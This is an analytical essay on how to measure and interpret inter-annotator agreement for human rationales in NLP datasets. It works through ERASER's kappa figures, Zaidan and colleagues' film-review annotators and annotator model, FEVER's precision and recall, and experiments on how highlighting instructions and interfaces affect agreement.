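The kappa expected from random marking rises with the share of text marked. At e-SNLI's 27.3%, three annotators marking at random would get a kappa of about 0.44 against their own majority vote, so the usual reading of kappa, in which 0 means chance agreement, doesn't apply to these rows.

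The legal data from the previous section show the size of the effect on real highlights. Xu and colleagues compared two experts directly and found a mean kappa of 0.24. If both experts marked their average amounts in a single case with that kappa, they would share about 150 words. Scoring each expert against those shared words as the "majority" would give kappas of 0.43 and 0.55. The mean would be 0.49, about twice the direct figure, with the same highlights.

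One easy way to avoid this is to leave the annotator out of the vote. Another is to average over pairs. Chiang and Lee, for example, had three workers mark each text, calculated kappa for each of the three pairs, and took the mean.

### Estimating agreement between two annotators

DeYoung and colleagues do not report pairwise agreement for the three affected datasets, but their precision and recall contain enough information for an estimate. Take a majority rationale of $m$ tokens from three annotators. All three marked a fraction $f$ of these tokens, and exactly two marked the rest. The annotators' average recall against the majority is therefore

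$$R = \frac{2+f}{3}$$

Two annotators share, on average, every token that all three marked and a third of the tokens that exactly two marked. That makes $m(1+2f)/3$ tokens, or $m(2R-1)$. If the annotators mark equal amounts, each marks $mR/P$ tokens, where $P$ is the average precision. F1 between two annotators is the shared amount divided by the amount each marked:

$$F_1^{\text{pair}} = P\left(2 - \frac{1}{R}\right)$$

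In the example with 10 tokens each, precision was 0.5 and recall was 1, so the formula gives the correct value, 0.50. When precision and recall are averages over many texts, the result is only approximate.

The derivation also shows that average recall against a majority of three can't fall below two thirds (about 0.67), except in a text where no token got two votes, because at least two of the three workers marked each token in the majority. BoolQ's recall of 0.726 is only slightly above that minimum. Taken at face value, it means that all three workers marked only about 18% of the majority's tokens.

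For e-SNLI, the estimated pairwise F1 is 0.67, compared with the reported 0.799. When two annotators each mark a share $p$ of the text, kappa equals $(F_1 - p)/(1 - p)$. In e-SNLI $p$ is 27.3%, which gives a pairwise kappa of 0.55. This is probably slightly too high, because the same assumptions predict a kappa of 0.77 against the majority, compared with the reported 0.743.

e-SNLI's interface may have added something as well, because workers could not highlight the premise of a neutral pair. Say the hypothesis has eight tokens and two workers mark two each, with one in common. Kappa over the hypothesis is 0.33. If a blocked premise of 12 tokens goes into the calculation, kappa rises to 0.44. DeYoung and colleagues do not state whether they counted those tokens.

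The formula gives a lower pairwise F1 for BoolQ, 0.40. However, some articles may have had no token with two votes, and scoring those as zero would lower the average recall. The standard deviation of recall implies that at most about 8% of the comparisons were such zeros. With 8% zeros, the estimate would be 0.47.

The printed BoolQ figures do contain a sign of special cases. On any single text, kappa can't be higher than F1, because kappa has a smaller numerator and a larger denominator:

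$$F_1 = \frac{2ad}{2ad + (b+c)d}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2(ad-bc)}{2ad + (b+c)(a+d) + b^2 + c^2}$$

The mean kappa over a set of texts therefore can't exceed the mean F1 over the same set, yet BoolQ's kappa is 0.618 and its F1 is 0.617. Rounding can't explain this, so DeYoung and colleagues must have handled some texts differently for the two scores. These were most likely texts where both the worker's rationale and the majority rationale were empty, since a program has to insert a value there or skip the text.

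The BoolQ articles in this comparison were also short, at 800 to 1,500 tokens, while the average BoolQ article in ERASER has about 3,600. A passage of the usual length takes up roughly a tenth of such an article. If the workers marked about that much, the pairwise kappa would be between 0.34 and 0.41.

### The film reviews

Precision for film reviews is 0.693, but recall is 0.989, the highest of any row. Two people highlighting independently would hardly ever produce a recall this high, because a recall of 1 means that one rationale contains all of the other.

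The explanation is probably that there were only two annotators. Two people cannot form a majority on a token that only one of them marked, so the rule for ties decides everything. If a token needs more than half the votes, the majority is the intersection of the two rationales, meaning the tokens that both annotators marked. If half the votes are enough, it is the union, meaning every token that either marked. One of the two figures then has to be 1:

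- An annotator has always marked all of the intersection, so recall against it is 1, and precision is the shared part divided by everything the annotator marked.
- Everything an annotator marked is in the union, so precision against it is 1. Recall is 1 only if the roles are swapped, with the annotator's rationale as the reference and the union as the thing to be scored.

The following account is a reconstruction from the printed averages. DeYoung and colleagues do not state the tie rule, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "movie_rationales"*, a public description of the same data, leaves the annotation process entry blank. The code that produced the row would confirm or refute the reconstruction.

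Under the intersection rule, 69.3% of what each annotator marked was also marked by the other. If they marked equal amounts, pairwise F1 is also 0.69. Under the union rule with swapped roles, each annotator marked 69.3% of the union, so their rationales overlap on 38.6% of it and pairwise F1 is 0.386 / 0.693, or 0.56. Both values are below the printed F1 of 0.799.

Assuming that the two annotators marked equal amounts of text makes their agreement look higher, if anything. If one marked twice as much as the other, the intersection rule would give 0.62 instead of 0.69. The union result wouldn't change, since it depends only on the sum of the two lengths.

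Mean recall is slightly below 1, and the shortfall fits the reconstruction surprisingly well. If recall were 1 for 95 reviews and 0 for one, the mean would be 0.990 and the standard deviation 0.102. The printed values are 0.989 and 0.102. Under the intersection rule, a single review where the two annotators had no token in common would produce this shortfall. Its majority would be empty, so its recall would be zero divided by zero, which programs often set to 0.

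The intersection rule seems more likely than the union rule. It doesn't require swapping the roles, and the caption describes the scores as the agreement of individuals with the majority, which suggests that the majority was the reference. The model results also weakly support the intersection. As a baseline, DeYoung and colleagues gave tokens random importance scores, and the area under the precision-recall curve for film reviews was 0.259. With random scores, that area is close to the share of tokens in the human rationale, so rationales in the test reviews cover about 26% of the text. Kappa should be about 0.74 if that 26% is the intersection and about 0.77 if it is the union. The printed 0.712 is closer to 0.74, but averaging over uneven reviews could easily account for a gap of this size.

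The pairwise kappa is similar for the intersection (0.51) and the union (0.46). Both values indicate "moderate" agreement and are well above the alpha of about 0.3 from a later experiment on film reviews.

According to the paper's appendix, the two annotators marked all 200 reviews in the test set, at about five minutes each. The agreement table covers only 96, and the paper does not explain why the other 104 are missing. Agreement may have been calculated early, on the reviews that both annotators had finished by then. It would be a bigger problem if the 96 had been chosen because they were easier, but nothing in the paper suggests this.

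### The team's own marks

The figures for MultiRC, FEVER and CoS-E do not have the majority problem, at least where one person made the existing rationale. They compare that rationale with one made by somebody else, so the kappas are much closer to pairwise agreement.

Each comparison was between the original annotators and a member of the team that built the benchmark. Team members know what a rationale is for and what the existing ones look like, which an ordinary annotator does not. DeYoung and colleagues don't say how many team members took part, what instructions they followed, or whether they could see the existing rationales. Their agreement with the original annotators shows how far an informed reader finds the rationales reasonable, but two crowd workers might agree less.

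The standard deviations help show how the annotators disagreed. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of $\mu$ have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which occurs only when every score is 0 or 1. For recall in CoS-E, that limit is 0.41 and the actual value is 0.371, so nearly all the recall scores must be close to 0 or 1. On roughly 15 to 20 of the 100 questions, the two annotators marked no words in common, and on most of the others, one rationale contained the other.

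Each question in ERASER's CoS-E has one continuous highlighted phrase, averaging about seven tokens out of 28. In so short a text, two annotators' phrases are likely to either overlap heavily or not overlap at all. Few questions therefore have agreement close to the mean kappa of 0.619. F1 averages about 0.8 when the phrases overlap and is zero otherwise.

MultiRC seems to show a similar but weaker pattern. Recall is again nearly all or nothing, with something like six to nine of the 99 items having zero recall. When annotators disagree on the remaining items, the difference typically seems to be one extra sentence. An average MultiRC paragraph has about 15 sentences, two or three of which form the rationale. If all sentences are equally long, and one annotator picks two while the other picks the same two plus one more, precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and kappa is 0.76. The reported values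 are 0.695, 0.910 and 0.728.

It isn't clear whether the team or the question writers tended to add the sentence. The team marked about 30% more text than the question writers if the existing rationales were the reference, but about a quarter less if the team's own marks were.

The 99 items may also not all be independent. The original table gives the count in "documents", but its figure for e-SNLI is the number of sentence pairs in the test set, so it evidently counts labelled items. All answer options for a MultiRC question share a rationale, so if the sample included several options for one question, a single disagreement about its sentences could be counted several times in the average.

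FEVER has the highest score but the least evidence behind it, with only 24 claims. A single claim on which the annotators' highlights didn't overlap would be enough to produce most of the standard deviation. The other 23 would then have a mean kappa of about 0.89, and a second such claim would lower the overall mean to about 0.82. We therefore can't establish from these figures that people agree more about FEVER than about MultiRC.

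### What the figures can support

DeYoung and colleagues disclosed most of this. Their table gives the number of texts, and its caption states which comparison they made for each dataset. They left Evidence Inference blank because they had paid for only one reading of each of 125 trial reports, at 31 minutes a report. A second reading would have taken about 65 hours and cost over $1,600.

They write that they would expect high agreement on those reports because the annotators were medical professionals. Expertise may not be enough to produce high agreement, though. Of the 76 kappas that Xu and colleagues calculated for their two legal experts, only 13 were above 0.4 and none reached 0.61. But legal judgments are very different from clinical trial reports, and annotators may find it much easier to agree on a sentence that reports a trial's result.

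The paper also describes its metrics as "reasonable starting measures", without claiming that they are the best. This refers to the metrics for scoring models' rationales, but it is fair to treat the human figures with the same caution, since they take up one table in a paper mainly about a benchmark.

Agreement with the majority is the right measure when researchers score models against a dataset's majority rationale, because it shows how well a typical person does on the same test. Researchers should exclude that person's highlights from the majority vote, though, since the model's highlights aren't counted in it either.

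Given these limits, the rows support different claims. The middle column gives the printed kappa where it already compared two rationales, and the estimate worked out above for the other rows.

| Dataset | Printed kappa | Kappa between two annotators | What the row supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.743 | About 0.55 | A precise figure for crowd workers who all followed e-SNLI's highlighting rules |
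| Film reviews | 0.712 | About 0.46–0.51 | Moderate agreement between two people marking the test reviews; no information about the training rationales, which one person marked |
| BoolQ | 0.618 | About 0.34–0.41 | Fair agreement on the evidence in short articles; no information about the single passages in the original data |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 0.728 | An informed reader usually picks the question writer's sentences, give or take one |
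| FEVER | 0.854 | 0.854 | High agreement on 24 claims, too few to rank FEVER against the others |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | 0.619 | An informed reader picks an overlapping phrase on about four questions in five |
| Evidence Inference | – | – | Nothing |

The e-SNLI row is the most trustworthy measurement because it covers the whole test set and its annotators were ordinary crowd workers who had no part in building ERASER. Its comparison with the majority needs correcting, but the correction is fairly well determined. The film-review and BoolQ estimates depend on more guesswork and could be off by about 0.1.

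Researchers still compare their own agreement figures with ERASER's. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 for rationales in single sentences from film reviews, 0.64 for sentences judged for grammar, and 0.46 for posts in the hate-speech dataset HateXplain. It concludes that these levels are "comparable to or exceed typical values" in rationale studies, and cites ERASER for those values. For the first two datasets, a language model had produced the rationales and two people checked them. Those two alphas could be high only because people who start from the same highlights have much less to disagree about than people who start from unmarked text.

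Comparing HateXplain with the ERASER table can lead to the opposite mistake, because it can make HateXplain's agreement look too low. Three people annotated each post, and their alpha of 0.46 is lower than every kappa in the table, but alpha compares annotators with each other rather than with their majority. The three annotators who each marked 10 tokens and shared five have an alpha of 0.45 but a kappa of 0.64 against their own majority, which is higher than the printed figures for BoolQ and CoS-E.

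## Disagreement about how much to mark

Two annotators can agree on which parts of a text are evidence for the label and still mark different amounts of text. Kappa and F1 come out low in this case, as they do when annotators disagree about what the evidence is.

Take a negative film review of 20 sentences, all about the same length. Sixteen of them retell the plot, and the other four are equally damning:

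> The script is dreadful.
> The lead cannot act.
> The effects look cheap.
> I walked out after an hour.

Suppose two annotators both think that only these four sentences are reasons to avoid the film. If the instruction asks for a sufficient rationale, they can each mark a different sentence, which gives an F1 of 0 and a kappa of −0.05. If each picks one of the four at random, they will choose the same sentence a quarter of the time. The table gives the average scores for this case and for other amounts of marking.

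| First annotator marks | Second annotator marks | Mean F1 | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four | One of the four | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Two of the four | Two of the four | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| One of the four | All four | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| All four | All four | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The annotators agree completely about relevance in every row.

This matters only if real texts offer such a choice. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) used a classifier to look for one in six datasets. They gave the classifier only the tokens that people had highlighted, deleted a growing random share of them, and recorded how quickly its prediction weakened. They also moved the deleted tokens into the unmarked text to see how soon that text supported the prediction by itself.

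For film reviews, the prediction held up well as highlighted tokens were deleted, and the deleted tokens were soon enough to support it on their own. The highlights therefore repeated the same evidence, more than in any other dataset. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, the prediction weakened quickly and the deleted tokens gave it little support on their own, which suggests that the highlighted words support the prediction mainly in combination. FEVER's highlights lost their effect quickly on both tests. Carton and colleagues call this a sign of irrelevant tokens, but according to their own key it indicates a concise rationale. These results are only indirect evidence about people, since a classifier may need only one word where a person would want a sentence.

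Annotators had to highlight every personal attack in comments by Wikipedia editors. In one example from Carton and colleagues, an annotator marked one attack in a comment and missed another. When the researchers removed the marked attack, the classifier's confidence that the comment was an attack fell by only 0.001, because the missed attack was still there.

Telling annotators to mark only enough evidence, not all of it, should therefore lower agreement more for film reviews than for e-SNLI. ERASER's agreement figures can't be used to test this, because the film-review figure comes from the later round, in which DeYoung and colleagues wanted all the evidence marked.

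Repetition also seems to have been a problem for the two human rights lawyers in Xu and colleagues' study, who complained that the case descriptions were too detailed and described the same events more than once. Their kappa tended to be lower for cases with more paragraphs (a correlation of −0.27), even though the same marks give a slightly higher kappa in a longer text. But the correlation is weak, and longer cases may also be harder in other ways.

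### Four annotators on the same reviews

In the first study of film-review rationales, Zaidan and colleagues let annotators decide how much to mark. They asked for "enough rationales to provide convincing support" and told annotators, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." They added that anyone who went back to a paragraph to look for more rationales was probably doing too much work. Annotators could also skim plot summaries, even if they missed an occasional rationale.

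Zaidan and colleagues split 150 randomly chosen reviews into three tasks of 50. In the first task, annotators only decided whether each review was positive or negative. In the second, they were given the label and marked rationales for it. In the third, they decided the label and marked rationales. Two of the paper's authors, AX and AY, did the tasks in a pilot, and two paid students, A1 and A2, then did them under more controlled conditions with more detailed guidelines.

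The table covers the second and third tasks. Each percentage is the share of the row annotator's rationales that overlap with at least one of the other annotator's rationales by at least one word.

| Annotator | Rationales per review | Also marked by A1 | By A2 | By AX | By AY | By anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5.02 | – | 69.6% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 91.4% |
| A2 | 10.14 | 42.3% | – | 50.2% | 67.8% | 80.9% |
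| AX | 6.52 | 49.0% | 68.0% | – | 79.9% | 90.9% |
| AY | 11.36 | 39.7% | 56.2% | 49.3% | – | 75.5% |

Annotator AY matched 80.1% of annotator A1's rationales, but A1 matched only 39.7% of AY's, mostly because AY marked more. AY marked about eleven phrases per review and A1 about five. If each of A1's phrases overlapped only one of AY's, A1 could match at most 44% of AY's phrases, which is close to the actual 39.7%.

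These overlaps are also far above chance. If every phrase were eight tokens long, about the average in ERASER's training reviews, and landed at random in a review of average length, AY would match about 20% of A1's rationales and A1 would match about 9% of AY's. The last column needs more caution because three other people together mark a lot of text. Random marking would match about 40% of A1's rationales there, compared with the actual 91.4%.

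Most likely, nearly everyone notices a common core of evidence, and some annotators go on to mark much more. But differences in thoroughness can't explain all of the disagreement. If all four had worked down the same list of evidence and stopped at different points, the three who marked more than A1 would have included all of A1's rationales. Instead, AY left out a fifth of them and AX more than a third. A2 and AY marked similar amounts, but they matched only 67.8% and 56.2% of each other's rationales. The guidelines allowed annotators to miss things, so these gaps don't show whether someone rejected a phrase or never looked for it.

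Individual habit seems to account for much of the difference in how many rationales annotators mark. A1 and A2 had the same guidelines, tool and setup, but A2 marked twice as many rationales as A1. In the pilot, AY marked nearly twice as many as AX. A2 marked more than A1 despite reading faster, taking 0.46 minutes to classify a review without marking it, compared with 1.04 minutes for A1.

### Overlaps of a single word

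The percentages in the table don't show how much of each phrase two annotators share. Suppose A1 marks five phrases and AY marks eleven, all eight tokens long, for totals of 40 and 88 tokens. If four of A1's phrases each overlap with one of AY's, the overlap percentages are the same whether each overlap is one token or the whole phrase. But F1 is 0.06 if each overlap is one token, for four shared tokens in total, and 0.50 if the overlapping phrases are identical, for 32.

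Counting rationales also makes an annotator who marks in short pieces look more thorough. On average, about 3.5 of A1's rationales per review overlapped with one of A2's, but about 4.3 of A2's overlapped with one of A1's. Some of A1's rationales must have covered two or more of A2's, so part of A2's higher count comes from splitting the same evidence into more pieces.

Two annotators can also mark overlapping text but disagree about what it shows. AX marked four passages as support for a positive label, and AY marked parts of the same passages as support for a negative one. One of them began, "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". A reader could take either the flaws or the movie coming together as the point of that sentence. Zaidan and colleagues left a review out of a pair's score when the two annotators disagreed about its label, so these four passages did not count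 as agreement.

Incomplete marking mattered little when rationales were used for their original purpose, training classifiers. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy was 88.5% without rationales, 91.7% with rationales for half the reviews, and 92.2% with rationales for all of them. Zaidan and colleagues also simulated a "lazy annotator" by keeping a random fraction of the rationales in every review. The results were much the same as when they kept every rationale in that fraction of the reviews. They suspected that real lazy annotators would be even more useful, because they would mark the most noticeable evidence first. A missing rationale does more harm in an agreement study, or when researchers score a model's highlights against a person's.

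### Asking for all the evidence

One remedy is to ask annotators for a comprehensive rationale. When DeYoung and colleagues did this for some of ERASER's texts, the share of text marked became about 2.5 times as large in film reviews and over three times as large in Evidence Inference. The figures below are for validation data, which researchers use to tune a model before the final test. The numbers of phrases per item are calculated by dividing DeYoung and colleagues' totals.

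| Validation data | Items | Share marked | Phrases per item | Tokens per phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original marks | 150 | 7.45% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Film reviews, all evidence | 50 | 19.10% | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Evidence Inference, original marks | 972 | 1.38% | 1.3 | 40.3 |
| Evidence Inference, all evidence | 101 | 4.47% | 5.0 | 35.2 |

In Evidence Inference, the entire increase came from extra snippets. The doctors marked nearly four times as many per question, and the snippets were slightly shorter. This is expected because trial reports often give a result in the abstract, the results section and the discussion, so an annotator who needs only one of these has several to choose from.

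The film reviews changed in a different way. The new annotators marked about 50% more phrases, and the phrases were nearly twice as long. The extra length accounts for more than half of the increase in marked tokens. Since an average sentence in these reviews has 21 tokens, the typical highlight grew from about a third of a sentence to about three fifths. Asking for all the evidence doesn't obviously require longer phrases. The new annotators may have preferred whole clauses or joined neighboring phrases, and the marking tool can also affect where people end a highlight.

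The original annotator may not have missed much evidence. When Zaidan and colleagues removed this person's rationales from the training reviews, classification became much harder, and they concluded that the rationales often covered most of the usable evidence. Carton and colleagues were surprised by how much their classifier's confidence fell without the rationales, since the guidelines had not asked annotators to mark all the evidence. Some of the additional text marked in the exhaustive round is therefore probably repetition, or the rest of a sentence whose key words were already marked.

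DeYoung and colleagues used different people and different reviews in the two rounds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction. Annotators can also differ widely under the same instruction. AY, who was told there was no need to mark everything, marked 11.36 rationales per review, close to the average of 11.8 for annotators who were supposed to mark everything.

The exhaustive rationales are so much longer than the originals that, even if they contained every token in the originals, kappa between the two could reach only about 0.51 for film reviews and 0.46 for Evidence Inference.

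### Precision and recall in FEVER

FEVER allows a better comparison because ordinary and expert annotators worked on the same claims. Measured against the experts' selections, the ordinary annotators had 95% precision and 72% recall, for an F1 of 0.82. Perfect precision would raise the F1 only to 0.84, while perfect recall would raise it to 0.98, so nearly all the disagreement was about how much to select.

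Individual annotators followed the same pattern. Thorne and colleagues found that 23 of the 25 people who labelled claims exceeded 90% precision, but only 16 exceeded 70% recall. Most could recognize evidence, but they varied in how long they searched for it.

Many of the omissions were sufficient rationales on their own. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* reports that volunteers who checked the competing systems' evidence found 308 new sets of evidence for claims that already had a verdict, and 280 of these sets were single sentences. The organizers sampled more heavily from claims that many systems had got wrong, so this count doesn't measure how common the problem is across the dataset. Among the claims checked, the problem was mostly missing evidence rather than wrong verdicts, since only three claims marked as supported or refuted had the wrong label.

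Thorne and colleagues allowed for this in their scoring. If different sets of sentences each support a claim, a system has to return only one complete set. Researchers could compare human annotators in the same way, by listing every sufficient set and then checking whether each person marked at least one. In the review with four damning sentences, any two annotators who each marked one of the four would then agree. However, somebody would have to find all the sets first, and an annotator who marked half the text would also pass unless the score penalized irrelevant marks.

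### A model of how an annotator marks

Another approach is to estimate each annotator's habits from the marks themselves. Zaidan and Eisner (2008) did this with a statistical model in *Modeling Annotators*. To train a better classifier, they needed to distinguish words an annotator had marked because they mattered from words marked only because they were next to something that mattered.

The model has two sets of numbers. The first, $\theta$, describes the task and gives every word a weight, which is positive if the word suggests a positive review and negative if it suggests a negative one. The second, $\phi$, describes the annotator. The probability of a label and a set of marks for the same text is

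$$p(\text{label}, \text{marks} \mid \text{text}) = p_\theta(\text{label} \mid \text{text}) \times p_\phi(\text{marks} \mid \text{text}, \text{label}, \theta)$$

The first factor is an ordinary classifier that adds up the weights of the words in a review. The second factor models the annotator and has two parts.

One part covers relevance, with one weight for how strongly the annotator tends to include words that support the label and another for how strongly the annotator avoids words that oppose it. For A0, the author who marked the 1,800 training reviews, these weights are 14.68 and 15.30. If both weights equal $\phi$, the odds that the annotator marks a word $w$ in a positive review are multiplied by $e^{\phi\theta_w}$, where $\theta_w$ is the word's own weight. The word "succeeds" has a $\theta$ of 0.13, so a $\phi$ of about 15 raises its odds by a factor of $e^{1.95}$, or about 7, compared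 with a neutral word. A $\theta$ of −0.13 would cut the odds by about the same factor.

The other part covers span habits. Between any two neighboring tokens, an annotator can start a phrase, continue it, end it or leave both tokens blank, and the model has a weight for each of these. A high weight for starting means the annotator marks many phrases, and a high weight for continuing means the phrases are long. Other weights depend on punctuation, on the grammar of the sentence, and on five words that often begin a rationale: "no", "not", "so", "very" and "quite". A0 tended strongly to end phrases on a full stop. Each time this happens, the weight of 3.55 multiplies the score for the whole set of marks by about 35. The model turns these scores into probabilities by comparing them across every possible way of marking the review.

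When an annotator marks the phrase "the two leads are wonderful", the relevance part can explain the choice of "wonderful". The other four words are little help in predicting the label, but the span part can explain why they were marked too, since the annotator may not have wanted to cut the phrase short.

To fit the model, Zaidan and Eisner first estimated $\theta$ from the labels alone. They then alternated between estimating $\phi$ with $\theta$ fixed and re-estimating $\theta$ with $\phi$ fixed until the estimates converged.

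### What differed between annotators

Six new annotators marked the same 100 reviews. Zaidan and Eisner used three of them to develop the model and reported results for the other three (A3, A4 and A5) and for A0 on those reviews. To test whether the annotators' styles differed, they predicted each person's marks with that person's own $\phi$ and then with everyone else's. The scores below measure prediction error per token, so lower is better. The last column is for a simple model based only on how often the annotator starts and stops marking.

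| Marks to predict | Own $\phi$ | A0's | A3's | A4's | A5's | Text ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 0.073 | – | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.088 | 0.135 |
| A3 | 0.068 | 0.084 | – | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.130 |
| A4 | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.084 | – | 0.085 | 0.153 |
| A5 | 0.044 | 0.058 | 0.044 | 0.047 | – | 0.111 |

Each annotator's own $\phi$ predicted their marks at least as well as anyone else's did, so the annotators' marking styles differ. A3 and A5 are an exception, since either one's $\phi$ predicted both people's marks equally well. A0's $\phi$ was the worst at predicting the other three annotators' marks. A0 had helped design the task and had marked many more reviews than the others, so this gap may partly reflect experience.

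The annotators also had a lot in common. Even the worst-fitting $\phi$ from another annotator gave much better predictions than the model that ignored the text. Switching from that $\phi$ to the annotator's own added only about a sixth to a quarter of the total improvement. Zaidan and Eisner printed individual weights only for A0, so their comparison shows that the annotators' styles differed, but not whether they differed in the number, length or boundaries of the phrases.

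They also tested whether the classifier did better with the right annotator's style. Accuracy on the 200 test reviews was between 74% and 77% with an annotator's own $\phi$, and between 71% and 75% with someone else's. They concluded that another annotator's style is better than none, but for A3, two of the three other styles gave exactly the 73% that the classifier reached without rationales. One percentage point is only two reviews, so the prediction errors are better evidence of different styles than these accuracies are.

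### Whether style and relevance can be separated

The model separates style from relevance partly by assumption. Zaidan and Eisner gave $\phi$ no weights for individual words such as "great". Such weights would have predicted the marks better, but the model could then have attributed frequent marking of "great" to a quirk of the annotator and learned nothing about the word. Omitting them was sensible for training a classifier, but it means the model can't count an annotator's preference for one kind of evidence as style.

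Suppose one annotator cares about acting and never marks complaints about special effects. Since $\phi$ can't represent this preference, fitting the model will change $\theta$ instead, as if "cheap" were weaker evidence that a review is negative. If researchers used the same $\theta$ for everyone, the preference would look like noise. In their earlier paper, Zaidan and colleagues listed three things a model of annotators should include: limited patience, sloppiness, and a bias towards some kinds of evidence. The span habits can represent some of the first two, but nothing in $\phi$ represents the third.

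Another problem is that, in the simplified version, the odds of marking a word depend only on the product $\phi\theta_w$. Two annotators would therefore have the same odds of marking each word if one saw every word as half as relevant as the other did but followed relevance twice as closely. Only the labels and the model's built-in bias toward small weights can distinguish them.

The labels and the marks were also hard to fit together. A set of 100 reviews has 100 labels but about 74,000 tokens that an annotator either marked or left blank. In the first experiments the marks dominated the fit, and the classifier became noticeably worse at predicting labels. Zaidan and Eisner solved this by reducing the influence of the marks to between a fiftieth and a three-hundredth. If relevance and span habits fully explained what people highlight, the two goals should have conflicted much less, so either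 something else affects the marks or the model represents relevance too crudely.

Zaidan and Eisner's model is crude because it assigns relevance only to single words. "I walked out after an hour" is as damning as "The script is dreadful", but none of its words is strongly negative. If an annotator highlights it, the model has to attribute most of the highlighting to habit or chance. Zaidan and Eisner chose single words to match earlier work, and they describe how to add combinations such as "not" followed by "gripping".

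The model also cannot represent well an annotator who stops after marking enough evidence. Zaidan and Eisner say in a footnote that people will probably mark most of the evidence when there is little of it, and only the strongest pieces when there is plenty. They suggest giving each review its own threshold for marking, but they did not include one. Without it, the model treats an annotator who marks one of four damning sentences as having found the other three less relevant.

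A more direct test would be to show each annotator the phrases that only the other marked and ask whether those phrases support the label. The two would differ mainly in thoroughness if A1 accepted most of AY's extra phrases, and about relevance if A1 rejected them. FEVER's comparison of experts with ordinary annotators was similar to this test, and the experts rarely left out a sentence that an ordinary annotator had chosen. But FEVER's claims are about matters of fact, and annotators may find it much harder to agree on whether cheap effects are a reason to avoid a film.

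## What instructions, interfaces and choice of annotators change

*Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment on instructions with 332 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The experiment kept the reviews the same, so it shows the effect of instructions more clearly than ERASER's two rounds of marking can.

Every participant read the same ten film reviews, which together had 2,254 words. Two were very positive, two very negative, two long, two short, and two were ambiguous because they mostly described the film. Participants first decided whether a review was positive or negative, then marked the words that supported their choice. Nobody took part in more than one version of the task, and the results for each version come from 18 people.

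### Six instructions for the same reviews

The first round compared six instructions:

- **Baseline:** select the most important words and phrases that suggest the label.
- **General:** the baseline, but only words and phrases that would suggest the same label in other reviews.
- **Target:** the baseline, plus a request to mark between 10% and 20% of the words.
- **Target with counter:** the same request, with a running percentage on the screen.
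- **Recommendation:** highlight the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to. This wording comes from Zaidan and colleagues.
- **All:** select every word and phrase that suggests the label.

Participants rarely disagreed about the labels. Krippendorff's alpha for labels was 1.0 on six of the ten reviews, whatever the instruction, and at least 0.8 on the other four. Alpha for rationales, averaged over the reviews, was between 0.28 and 0.35. When Sullivan and colleagues repeated three of the instructions with new participants, it was between 0.30 and 0.32.

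Agreement depended much more on the review than on the wording of the instructions. In the first round, alpha on a single review ranged from 0.12 to 0.62. Short reviews tended to have the highest agreement, and long and ambiguous ones the lowest.

The instructions also had little effect on how much people marked. The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the instruction, and these differences were not statistically significant. Individuals given the same instruction differed more. Under the recommendation wording, a quarter of participants marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%. Two people who marked 8.8% and 18.2% of the words could reach a kappa of only about 0.60, even if the second person marked every word the first did.

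The wording of the instruction did change how many people marked a few phrases. One reviewer refused to give away the plot and told readers "you'll be glad I didn't say too much". Eleven of the 18 people with the general instruction marked "you'll be glad", compared with three to five under the baseline, recommendation and all-evidence wordings. The phrase has little to do with this film but sounds positive in any context, so the instruction worked as intended, though it didn't make people agree more overall.

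### Dragging and clicking

In those rounds, participants could click single words or drag across several. In the last round, Sullivan and colleagues kept the recommendation wording but removed dragging for two groups. They told one of these groups to select "words" instead of "words and phrases".

| | Dragging allowed, "words and phrases" | Clicking only, "words and phrases" | Clicking only, "words" |
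|---|---|---|---|
| Median share marked | 14.2% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Mean alpha | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Marked "worst" | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Marked at least "worst movie" | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Marked all of "worst movie I have seen" | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The last three rows refer to a short review that begins, "This has to be the worst movie I have seen." All 54 people marked "worst". They differed only in how much of the rest of the phrase they marked, which both the interface and the instruction affected. If one annotator marks the whole phrase and another marks only "worst", their F1 on the sentence is 0.33, although they mean the same complaint.

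Removing the option to drag more than halved the median share of text that people marked but did not change their agreement. The dragging group's alpha, averaged over the ten reviews, was 0.29, which matched the figure for the group that could only click. Agreement rose only when people limited to clicking also had to choose "words", and their alpha was higher than the other clicking group's on all ten reviews. However, the same 36 people produced all ten comparisons, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than ten separate experiments.

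In Sullivan and colleagues' results, asking annotators to choose "words" appears to improve consistency more than removing dragging does. However, they had no group that could drag but had to choose "words", so it isn't clear whether the instruction would work without the clicking. They still suggest leaving out dragging if consistency is the goal. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) also suggests that its drag-enabled interface may have added noise, on the grounds that making annotators click each word increases agreement.

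The "words" group probably agreed more because its members mostly marked single words and favored adjectives, so they had fewer decisions to make about where a phrase starts. Single words made up 71.0% of the group's marks, compared with 46.8% in the other clicking group. The "words" group marked 22.0% of the adjectives in the reviews but at most 6.7% of any other part of speech. The dragging group marked 31.3% of the adjectives and between 10.3% and 25.1% of each other part of speech.

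The drawback of this gain is that the marked words can mean little without their context. The same short review ends with a joke that the film is worth watching only if every other film on earth had been destroyed. In the clicking group with the "words and phrases" instruction, 12 of 18 people marked "destroyed", which on its own tells a reader nothing about the film, and only three marked the word before it.

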